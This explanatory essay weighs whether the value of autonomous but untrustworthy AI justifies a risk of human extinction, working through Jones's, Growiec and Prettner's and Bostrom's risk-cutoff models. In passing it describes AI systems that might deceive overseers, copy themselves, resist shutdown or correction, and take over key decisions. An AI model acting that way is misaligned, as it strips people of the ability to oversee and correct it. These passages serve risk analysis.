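# Is the Value of Autonomous but Untrustworthy AI Worth a Risk of Human Extinction?

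## What is being weighed

An autonomous AI system carries out long tasks, such as completing a software project or investigating a research question, by choosing its own steps without a person approving each one. It is untrustworthy when its makers cannot show that it will stay within its authorised scope, especially where the stakes are high. Suppose a developer has an autonomous but untrustworthy system that does valuable work, and thinks there is some chance that the system, or a successor it helps to build, will kill everyone. The successor most people have in mind is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The developer has to decide whether the benefits justify going ahead.

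For years this question mostly occupied philosophers and economists who work with thought experiments. It became practical in 2026 because AI systems had grown far more autonomous within a year, while people responsible for their safety said openly that they could not promise control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the head of alignment science (research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief of global affairs,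 Lehane (2026), wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone, and asked for mandatory national rules.

### Autonomy and trustworthiness

Autonomy comes in degrees, and it differs from ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. As an operator, the user decides what to look for, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. As a consultant, the user reviews the agent's plan, then answers its questions while it does the reading, and can pause it or ask for changes but cannot take over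 the work. The model and its tools are the same in both cases. A simple program that runs calculations in the background all night therefore has more autonomy than a very able agent that must ask before each action.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars to describe the autonomy of AI agents. A system at the bottom of the scale can act only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates, while one at the top performs every task without oversight or control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that no system in operation has reached the top. The systems in dispute are below that level and work alone for long stretches, though somebody can still, in principle, step in.

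Trustworthiness depends on what the makers can show, so a system may behave perfectly for years and still be untrustworthy. In safety-critical industries, makers often demonstrate safety with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. The setting affects how much evidence is needed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a program that recommends trades with one that executes them with millions of dollars, and evidence that is sufficient for the first may fall well short for the second.

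Most real agents fall somewhere in between. The ones in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran computer commands and managed files on their own, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. They could therefore do damage without stopping to ask.

Reducing human oversight of an AI system creates both the profit and the danger. If a person must check each of a thousand steps, the firm pays for that person's time as well as for the machine. Without the checks, the firm saves that money, but a wrong step is more likely to go unnoticed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the general point that more autonomy creates value by sparing human effort, and that a system can gain autonomy only through weaker or less frequent oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of control, which people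 lose as a system gains autonomy. Giving up control does little harm if the system is trustworthy, and limited harm if the system is weak, since people can repair the damage. The extreme danger comes from a system that is at once highly capable, autonomous and untrustworthy. Such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down.

### Extinction and other catastrophes

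In this dispute, extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Greaves gives examples in which people survive. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Or a nuclear war might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds technological civilisation.

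A pandemic that killed a billion people would be neither of these things if the world recovered from it. The cases differ in whether the world recovers, and nobody can be sure of that at the time. For example, a dictatorship that looks permanent may collapse after thirty years.

Public estimates often don't separate these categories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes outcomes other than extinction. A calculation that treats such a figure as the probability of extinction will be wrong.

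### The basic comparison

Let p be the extinction risk, meaning the probability that building the system leads to the death of all humans. Let V be the value of success and A the value of the best alternative to building now. Score extinction at zero, so that V and A measure how much better each outcome is than extinction. Building then comes out ahead if

(1 − p) × V > A

The left side is an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $100. Extinction adds nothing to the sum because it is assigned a value of zero. Rearranging the inequality gives p < 1 − A/V, so building has the higher expected value only if the extinction risk is below the cutoff on the right side.

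Suppose that life without the system scores 100, extinction scores 0, and success would double the score to 200. With a 10% risk of extinction, building the system has an expected value of 0.9 × 200 = 180, which beats 100. Building is worthwhile until the risk reaches a cutoff of 50%. If success would raise the score by only 5%, to 105, then at the same 10% risk building is worth 94.5, which is less than 100, and the cutoff drops to just under 5%.

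The same arithmetic can produce very high cutoffs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence conquered ageing. If only expected years of life count, developing superintelligence is worth any extinction risk p below about 97%, because (1 − p) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be about 33%.

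Whether the risk is worth taking depends largely on the alternative. Suppose the developer in the first example could wait while researchers cut the extinction risk to 2%, and that the delay reduces the value of the benefits by 6 points. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 200 − 6 = 190. That is more than the 10% gamble is worth, even though the gamble is worth far more than giving up on the system for good.

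The inequality also covers only two outcomes, and a real launch could have others. If there is also a 5% chance of a permanent tyranny that scores 20, the chance of success falls to 85%, and building is worth 170 + 1 = 171 instead of 180. This lowers the value by nearly as much as five more percentage points of extinction risk would, so a calculation that counts only extinction overstates the value of launching. An outcome worse than extinction would score below zero and lower the value even more.

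Greaves adopts expected value because it is the orthodox standard for choices under uncertainty, but leaves room for other rules. Some people will not accept it for a gamble that humanity can take only once and cannot undo. Those who do accept it can still disagree about the value of success, the extinction risk and the best alternative, as well as whose good should count and who, if anyone, may act on the answer.

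### Where people disagree

The value of success is hard to state because money is a poor measure of it. An extra $1,000 is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, as the economist Charles Jones remarks in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Each additional dollar of income adds less to well-being than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. One common assumption is that every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, $1,000 does nearly ten times as much for someone living on $10,000 a year as for someone living on $100,000. A world fifty times richer would therefore be far less than fifty times better, and a cutoff calculated from raw income would be far too high.

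Economists compare income with deaths using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they spend $10 million and avert one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes roughly that figure for an American aged 40 with 40 years to live. That is $250,000 for each year of life, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. At that rate, a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as giving up about 6% of one's consumption, and AI would have to deliver more than that to be worth the risk. But the figure reflects how people treat small risks to themselves, so applying it to a large chance of everyone's death is a large extrapolation.

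The value of a future benefit also depends on the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. At 3% a year, a benefit 24 years away counts for about half its full value, and one a century away for about a twentieth. Bostrom uses the rate only for pure time preference, which is caring less about something merely because it comes later, and accounts separately for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Discounting matters when losses and gains fall at different times, as when people risk death soon to gain extra centuries of life. In Jones's simplest model, the growth and the danger both arrive at once, so the discount rate does not affect the answer.

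The extinction risk, p, is a judgement, because there are no past launches of superintelligence from which to estimate it. Axios notes that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The risk can also change, since further research and testing can make a launch safer. The rate at which they lower the risk, called safety progress, is one of the things that make waiting attractive.

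Bostrom argues that waiting is also risky, since people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. Humanity also faces a continuing risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a well-behaved superintelligence might reduce. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work) compares this background risk with the one-time risk of launching AGI. At the paper's illustrative rate of 0.1% a year, the background risk adds up to an almost 10% chance of extinction over a century.

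The economics writer Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, thinks laboratories keep going mainly because they believe somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't. Suppose that in the worked example a rival will build it if the laboratory holds back, and that the rival's version carries a 15% extinction risk. Holding back is then worth only 0.85 × 200 = 170, and launching with a 10% risk looks like the responsible choice. Any laboratory that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can reason the same way.

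Whose good counts may change the answer more than any of these. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter for how they affect particular people, here those who now exist. On an impersonal view, the good of people who may or may not come to exist also counts. If a drug left everyone alive today healthy and content but unable to have children, the loss on the person-affecting view would be limited to the disappointment of those who wanted them, while on the impersonal view nearly everything would be lost, because all later generations would vanish. In the earlier example, success scores 200 and the alternative 100. Adding a million points to each for the generations that would follow lowers the cutoff from 50% to about 0.01%. This assumes that those generations would follow on either path unless the launch kills everyone, which defenders of building can dispute.

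The beings whose interests count may also include non-humans. Greaves allows that replacing humanity with other intelligent and sentient beings, even artificial ones, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Anyone who agrees would not assign zero value to every outcome in which humans go extinct. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2026) regards this line of thought as itself dangerous. He charges that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

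The remaining question is who may decide whether to take the risk. Extinction would mostly harm people other than the developer, so a developer who weighs only private gains and losses will accept more risk than is good for everyone. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to stop the project, and who sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. That person may care a great deal about humanity's future and still find a 1% risk to it less important than a ruined career. Better incentives would still leave open whether a developer may take this risk without other people's permission. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. But unlike a patient, who can refuse surgery, some eight billion people would be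 exposed to the risk of a launch whether or not they agreed.

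## The argument from economic growth

Everybody would bear the risk of a launch, but they might also share in the wealth that follows it. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half, which doubles living standards every 35 years. At 10% a year, they would double every seven years, and after four decades people would consume about 55 times as much as they do now. That is slightly more than the gap between the United States and the world's poorest countries today.

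AI might produce growth like that by speeding up research. New ideas drive growth in rich economies, and the supply of ideas depends on the number of researchers. Jones estimates that 10% annual growth would require the number of researchers to rise at least five times as fast as it does now. Nobody can train humans that quickly, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can support.

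AI might also remove the limit that human labour places on economic growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that an economy can keep adding machines per person but not human labour per person, so the need for human work eventually limits growth. Once machines can do every job, output can grow about as fast as firms add computing power and robots, which they estimate at 20 to 30% a year. In their account, the fastest growth also requires AI to act autonomously, because waiting for managers, generals and politicians to make decisions would slow the economy too much. They therefore link explosive growth to an AI takeover, in which AI makes the key decisions and people can no longer interfere. If they are right, people can reach the richest future only by giving up control of AI, which makes extinction possible.

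A person can want that wealth for good reasons. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, lists art, science, time with one's children and better care for one's grandparents among the things abundance buys. The poorest people would buy food and medicine first. People often accept some risk of death for money, for instance when they take a dangerous job because it pays better. If a small gain can justify a small risk, a gain large enough to end poverty everywhere might justify a large one. How large a risk it could justify depends on how much better life gets as people grow richer.

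### Jones's stopping rule

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) uses two models to work this out. Jones circulated the paper in 2023, a year before a journal published it. He has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Platypus Economics notes that he wrote this paper and a later one on safety spending, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), before the move.

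In the first model, an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs and has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Society chooses how long to run it. Because all the growth and danger arrive at once, the "years" measure how heavily society uses the AI. If humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level forever.

For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, running the AI for one more year adds 10%, or $4,000, to her consumption in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance that she loses all those later years. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, that risk costs her $2,500 for each later year. The gain is larger, so the AI should run. At a 2% risk, the cost rises to $5,000, more than the gain, and society should never switch the AI on.

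Let g be the growth rate, δ (delta) the yearly extinction risk and v the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Society should keep running the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

The rule comes from maximising expected well-being. If society runs the AI for T years, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and each survivor enjoys well-being u(c) from consuming c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today. Running the AI slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of δ per year, so the expected loss is δ × u(c) per year. It also raises consumption by g × c per year, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to well-being, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). Dividing the loss and the gain by c × u′(c) gives the rule, with v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)). Population size and the number of future years multiply the loss and the gain equally, so they cancel out.

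In the United States, v is about 6, so with 10% growth the AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. A 1% yearly risk requires growth of at least 6%, so anyone who expects AI to raise growth from 2% to 4% cannot use this argument to defend that risk.

Society eventually stops running the AI because v rises as people get richer. Extra dollars matter less to them, and they have a better life to lose. How fast v rises depends on how quickly the returns to consumption diminish. Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v rises slowly. It must rise from 6 to 10 before a 1% risk outweighs 10% growth, which takes nearly six doublings of consumption. On these assumptions, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but leaves humanity with only a 67% chance of survival.

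The gain from this gamble is smaller than the 55-fold rise suggests. If death scores 0 and a year of life today scores 6, a year of life after the rise scores 10 under logarithmic utility. One unit is the value of a year's consumption, with each dollar valued at what an extra dollar is worth today. With a two-thirds chance of survival, the gamble has an expected score of about 6.7, only 12% better than today. Stopping after 20 years would improve on today by 9% and carry an 18% risk. Even someone who accepts logarithmic utility could therefore get most of the benefit with little more than half the risk.

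### Why the returns to wealth matter so much

Economists use a curvature parameter, which Jones writes as γ (gamma), to describe how fast returns diminish. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. The same parameter measures aversion to risk, since someone who quickly comes to value extra money less as they get richer will not risk much to get more of it.

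With γ at 2 and everything else unchanged, society runs the AI for only four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the accepted risk of extinction falls from 33% to 4%. With γ at 3, society stops after about two and a half years, having accepted a risk of 2%. In each case, society stops once v has risen from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, v rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough.

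This result follows from a ceiling on well-being. With a curvature of 2, a year of life scores 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The score is 6 now and would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, 6.9 if it rose tenfold and 6.98 after the 55-fold rise. It would stay below 7 however much consumption grew, so economists call this kind of utility bounded. The logarithmic score, by contrast, passes 8 at ten times today's consumption and has no upper limit. If a society with bounded utility ran the AI for the full 40 years, it would have a 67% chance of a life that scores 6.98. That gives an expected score of less than 4.7, much worse than the 6 it would have had without running the AI.

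Jones supports the ceiling on well-being partly because, without it, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. The intuition is that people who already live well need extra years of life more than extra goods. He puts this more simply in his lecture slides, Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where he remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

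A defender of the growth argument can answer that a fourth television is the wrong example. Someone in 1870 could not have bought antibiotics or a flight to see a distant relative at any price, and great wealth might again bring goods that no one can imagine now. The ceiling also comes from a formula that economists fit to choices people make at ordinary incomes, and no one has observed how people value a hundredfold rise. Still, the observed choices support more caution than the logarithmic assumption, which sets the curvature at 1. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) gives the measured curvature as about 1.5, and Growiec and Prettner read most of the empirical estimates as lying above 1. Utility is bounded at any curvature above 1, though just above 1 the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

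### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that launching the AI kills everyone. If humanity survives, growth is faster from then on. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year. Jones uses the model to find a cutoff, the highest one-time risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
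| About 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle row is easy to reconstruct. Jones uses a discount rate of 1% a year after allowing for births, and 1% of people die each year, so well-being counts for 2% less with each year that passes. Living at the ceiling of 7 for ever is then worth 7 / 0.02 = 350. Life today is 1 point below the ceiling, and ordinary growth shrinks that shortfall by 2% a year. Its discounted total is 1 / 0.04 = 25, so a future without AI is worth 325. With 10% growth, the shortfall shrinks faster and totals only 1 / 0.12, or about 8, so the future is worth 342 and the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall immediately, so the future is worth the full 350, but the cutoff rises only to 7.1%.

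Most of what AI can add through consumption alone would therefore arrive anyway, but later. A society that doesn't take the risk still approaches the ceiling as its consumption grows by 2% a year. If its consumption didn't grow, the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 14%, twice as high. The case for taking a large risk to get rich is therefore strongest for people who think ordinary progress is about to stop.

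Longer lives change the result because they avoid the ceiling on how good a year can be. Suppose AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Well-being then loses only 1.5% of its weight each year, and a future with 10% growth is worth about 458, so the cutoff rises to 29%. Extra consumption can only raise a good year's score from 6 towards 7, but extra life adds whole years that score 6 or more. Disease and extinction both take such years away, so a person who cares about her own survival can accept more risk of one to reduce her risk from the other.

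Nearly all of the 29% cutoff comes from the assumed fall in mortality. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the same formula would still give a cutoff of about 26%. Anyone who cites Jones to defend a one-in-four risk is therefore relying on cures for disease, and would have to show that the dangerous system is the one that will find them. Using a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, reduces the cutoff if AI only speeds up growth but increases it sharply if AI also extends life.

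The mortality result also depends heavily on how the model values additional people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster, and the extra people's well-being counts as part of the gain. harsimony objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely change birth rates as well. harsimony calculates that if AI raised population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff would be 52% for a planner who adds up everyone's well-being, 36% if each doubling of the population counted equally, and 8% if the value of a larger population had an upper limit, as the value of consumption does.

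### Rich and poor

The stopping rule gives different answers for rich and poor people, because a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poor person than to a rich one. Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing than rich people to take the gamble.

Under his formula with a curvature of 2, an American with average consumption would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption and would accept up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years' consumption and would accept less than 0.8%. Under logarithmic utility, the three limits are much closer together, between 1.5% and 1.9%.

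The direction of this result is more credible than its size. If γ is 2, the formula gives a year of life zero value at about $5,700 of yearly consumption and a negative value below that, which implies that being alive is worse than being dead. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Economists fitted the formula to American choices, so it cannot predict how much risk a farmer in a very poor country would accept.

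The model also assumes that everyone's income rises by the same percentage. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduces for Stanford's business school, Jones says that the owners of AI companies could become fabulously rich, though he thinks that people at the bottom could gain at the same time. He considers how to divide the gains a question of politics and values. A poor person whose income does not rise would bear the risk without benefiting. Poor countries could also achieve much of the same gain more safely. Living standards in the United States are already about fifty times higher than in the least developed countries, so those countries could in principle become vastly richer with existing technology. Their poverty is a strong reason to want growth, but a weaker reason to risk extinction for it.

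### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner estimate the extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept and arrive at a far lower figure. They compare a world where humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year. If the AI turns out to have the wrong goals, everyone dies at once. In their main case, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic. This planner would launch the AI only if the extinction risk were below 0.28%. The limit falls to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

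They also allow for extinction that comes later, which Jones's single gamble leaves out. An AI might start with good goals and then resist correction when its makers find a mistake in them. (Researchers call an AI that accepts correction corrigible.) The planner would accept certain extinction if at least 196 years of 30% growth came first. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 is worth 0.28% of the whole future, so the planner stakes the same share as before. A disaster 50 years after the takeover would destroy about 22% of the future's value, and the planner would tolerate a 1.2% chance of it. In one version, the yearly danger rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, and the planner never launches the AI.

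The two economists then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask how much the planner would pay to make it safe. They use logarithmic utility, since with higher curvature the planner would give up almost everything. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year. This seems less extreme if the economy grows by 30% a year. Consumption then rises eightfold in about seven years, so a society that gave up seven-eighths of it would reach each level of wealth about seven years late. The first years would still be very hard, because people would live on an eighth of what they consume now. The calculation does not show whether any amount of spending could make AI that safe.

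Curvature alone does not explain why the limit in Growiec and Prettner's main case is so low. With a curvature of 1.5, Jones's second model gives a cutoff of about 10% when growth is 10%. Growiec and Prettner assume growth three times as fast, which should make their planner accept more risk.

The difference comes from the value they place on being alive. They set well-being at zero at the level of consumption below which a person dies, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. On this scale, a person today is more than 99% of the way to the ceiling on well-being, so even endless growth can add less than half a percent. The scale also makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $17 million for an average American. Jones's figure, based on what people pay for safety, is six years' consumption. With his figure, their planner's cutoff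 in the main case would be about 16%.

So the limit of 0.28% is much stricter than people's ordinary attitudes to risk can support. It also implies that an American could survive on less than a dollar a year. Growiec and Prettner have a separate reason for treating extinction more severely than an individual death, which is that extinction leaves no children or anyone else to carry on. That may well justify a lower cutoff than Jones's, but the argument rests on what humanity as a whole would lose, not on the curvature of utility.

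### Objections to the models

Jones admits that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his first model are "completely made up". Under logarithmic utility, moving from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. His second model calculates the highest acceptable risk, which doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. Making a decision still requires comparing that cutoff with an estimate, but a rough estimate may be enough. For example, a person with a curvature of 2 who wants only faster growth need not settle whether the risk is 10% or 50%, because both are far above the cutoff of 4.9%.

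The first model also compares AI with a world that never gets any richer, which overstates the benefit of AI. The second includes 2% growth in the alternative, but under nearly logarithmic utility the cutoff for 10% growth is still 35%. To defeat the growth argument, critics therefore need to show that well-being levels off as people get rich, as well as pointing to ordinary growth.

A more damaging problem is that both models let fast growth begin as soon as society accepts the danger. Jones (2026) gives reasons to doubt this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If machines take over 17 of the 20 tasks needed to make a product, the three that people still do will limit output. The large gains therefore come only when machines can do almost everything, but an attacker needs to break only one link, for instance by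 hacking the financial system. In the interview with McDowell, Jones says that growth in his simulations accelerates so slowly that it is barely noticeable for about 75 years, and that he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

A delay in faster growth lowers the cutoff. Suppose humanity takes the one-time risk at launch, but growth stays at 2% for another 25 years before it jumps to 10%. With a curvature of 2, the second model's cutoff falls from 4.9% to just under 2%. The effect would be smaller if most of the danger also came late, but then society would have time to learn about the system before facing it.

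Jones concedes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could justify lower cutoffs.

Finally, both papers assume a single planner who weighs everyone's interests and whose decision binds the whole world. harsimony calls the assumption that society can decide together "a big if". The planner is still useful as a standard. If a planner who counts the benefits to everyone would refuse a gamble, a company that keeps part of the profits and bears a tiny part of the harm has no good argument from growth for taking it. If the planner would accept the gamble, that does much less to show that a company may take it.

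The people who decide may also differ from the planner in their attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies who, judging by their careers, seem unusually willing to accept existential risk, and who may feel that rivals leave them no choice. Jones also suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. That would put them closer to the person who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction than to the one who stops at 4%.

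A planner would also keep track of the risks humanity had already taken. With a curvature of 2, people who had become ten times richer would value a year of life at 69 years' consumption, and another period of 10% growth would justify a yearly risk of only about 0.15%. Separate developers don't keep a shared tally of risk. If ten of them each launched a system with an independent 4.9% risk of extinction, each could claim to have stayed within Jones's cutoff, but the combined risk would be 39%.

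## The argument from lives saved

In Jones's second model, halving mortality raised the acceptable extinction risk far more than any amount of extra consumption did. Bostrom bases his whole argument on longer lives. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

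### Surgery and Russian roulette

People who oppose building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A player with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver takes a 17% risk of death that they could avoid by not playing. Bostrom rejects the comparison because not building superintelligence would not keep anyone safe. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live several more months, while her risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rises. Surgery might kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health. She might reasonably accept a high risk, depending on how much she values those years and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

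Refusal has a downside in both cases, but the analogy makes humanity's condition look more urgent than it is. The heart patient has months to live, whereas the average person has about 40 years, and fewer than 1% of people die in any one year. Surgeons can also use earlier operations to estimate the danger, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Human extinction would also kill the patient's children, who would survive a failed operation.

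Bostrom deliberately limits the argument to the person-affecting view, which counts only people who now exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launch or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If the yearly risk of death stays constant at m, people live for another 1/m years on average. Bostrom writes m₀ for the risk without superintelligence and m₁ for the risk after a successful launch. He also gives life before and after a launch the quality weights q₀ and q₁. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years per person, meaning years of life multiplied by how good they are. Launching is worth (1 − p) × q₁/m₁, because with probability p everyone dies at once. Launching therefore comes out ahead if

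p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a 2.5% yearly risk of death, and an average of 1,400 years to a 0.07% risk. If life is equally good with or without a launch, the formula gives the cutoffs already mentioned, about 97% for 1,400 years and about 33% if a launch adds only 20 years, perhaps because medicine still cannot stop ageing. Both cutoffs are higher if a launch also makes life better.

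| Quality of life after success | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The right-hand column shows how far a large improvement in the quality of life can raise the cutoff without any great medical advance. But wealth alone probably could not make life ten times as good. Jones's model puts a ceiling on well-being, and with a curvature of 2, extra consumption can make a year of life at most a sixth better than it is now. Even that improvement would raise the 33.3% cutoff only to about 43%.

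The risk in the formula is the risk of extinction. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the acceptable probability of building one could be higher, plausibly as high as 100%. This holds only if the survivors get the long lives too. If such a system were certain to kill half of humanity and left the other half with their ordinary 40 remaining years, people would live another 20 years on average, half of what they could expect without it.

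Bostrom treats the choice between now and never as a first step. His later models include the option of waiting while the system becomes safer, which usually lowers the risk people should accept.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

The figure of 40 years is world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded down. For the 1,400 years, Bostrom assumes that people of every age have the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. A constant risk of 0.07% gives an average of about 1,400 years. At that rate, about 7% of people would die within the first century, and half within 970 years.

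To reach this figure, medicine would have to rejuvenate people who are already old and keep everyone in the condition of a 20-year-old indefinitely. Curing diseases one by one would not be enough. Everyone would also need access to the treatment, and the world would have to stay as safe as today's rich countries for more than a thousand years. Bostrom still considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides.

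Much less optimistic assumptions still give a high cutoff. If success gave people another 200 years on average, the cutoff would be 80%. If the treatment arrived ten years after the launch, the 97.1% cutoff would fall by less than a percentage point. If only one person in ten ever received it, and the others lived no longer than they do now, people would live another 176 years on average and the cutoff would be 77%. In that case, though, the average would not show that nine people in ten would risk death for no benefit.

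### When extra years are worth less

The argument so far has counted a person's next year and her thousandth equally, but most people do not value their lives this way. Bostrom gives the example of a coin toss that doubles your remaining lifespan if it lands heads and kills you at once if it lands tails. The expected number of years stays the same, but few people would accept the bet, and many would still refuse if heads also paid $10,000.

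To allow for this reluctance, Bostrom values x years of life at x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ is again a curvature parameter. Health economists' estimates of how people value length of life imply a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.35, and he mostly uses 0.26. A life twice as long is then worth about 1.7 times as much, and one 35 times as long about 14 times as much. That lowers the cutoff for 1,400 years from 97.1% to 92.8%, and for a 20-year gain from 33.3% to about 26%.

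Jones's γ describes how fast extra consumption loses value, while Bostrom's describes how fast extra years of life do. At a γ of 0.26, doubling the length of a life reduces the value of another year by only about a sixth. One person can have a high γ for consumption and a low one for years, since she may have little use for a second house but a lot for a second lifetime. Jones's values also can't be used in Bostrom's formula, because a γ of 1 or more would make immediate death infinitely bad, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

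Discounting has a larger effect than curvature. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the next 1,400 years are worth only as much as 33 years at full weight, while the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. Bostrom's formulas then give these cutoffs for the choice between now and never:

| Assumptions | Every year counts equally | Curvature of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97.1% | 92.8% |
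| 3% discount rate | 44% | 35% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% | 61% |

Most of Bostrom's later models assume a 3% discount rate, a doubling in the quality of life and a curvature of 0.26. These assumptions imply a cutoff of 61%, well below 97%. For someone who shares his discount rate but doubts that life would become twice as good, the cutoff is 35%.

Even these figures may be too high, because a curvature of 0.26 still implies a great willingness to gamble. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of either dying immediately or living about 102 more years, a gamble many people would surely refuse. Health economists also estimate curvature from choices about ordinary lifespans, and people may value the difference between 500 and 1,000 years quite differently from the difference between 20 and 40.

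### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

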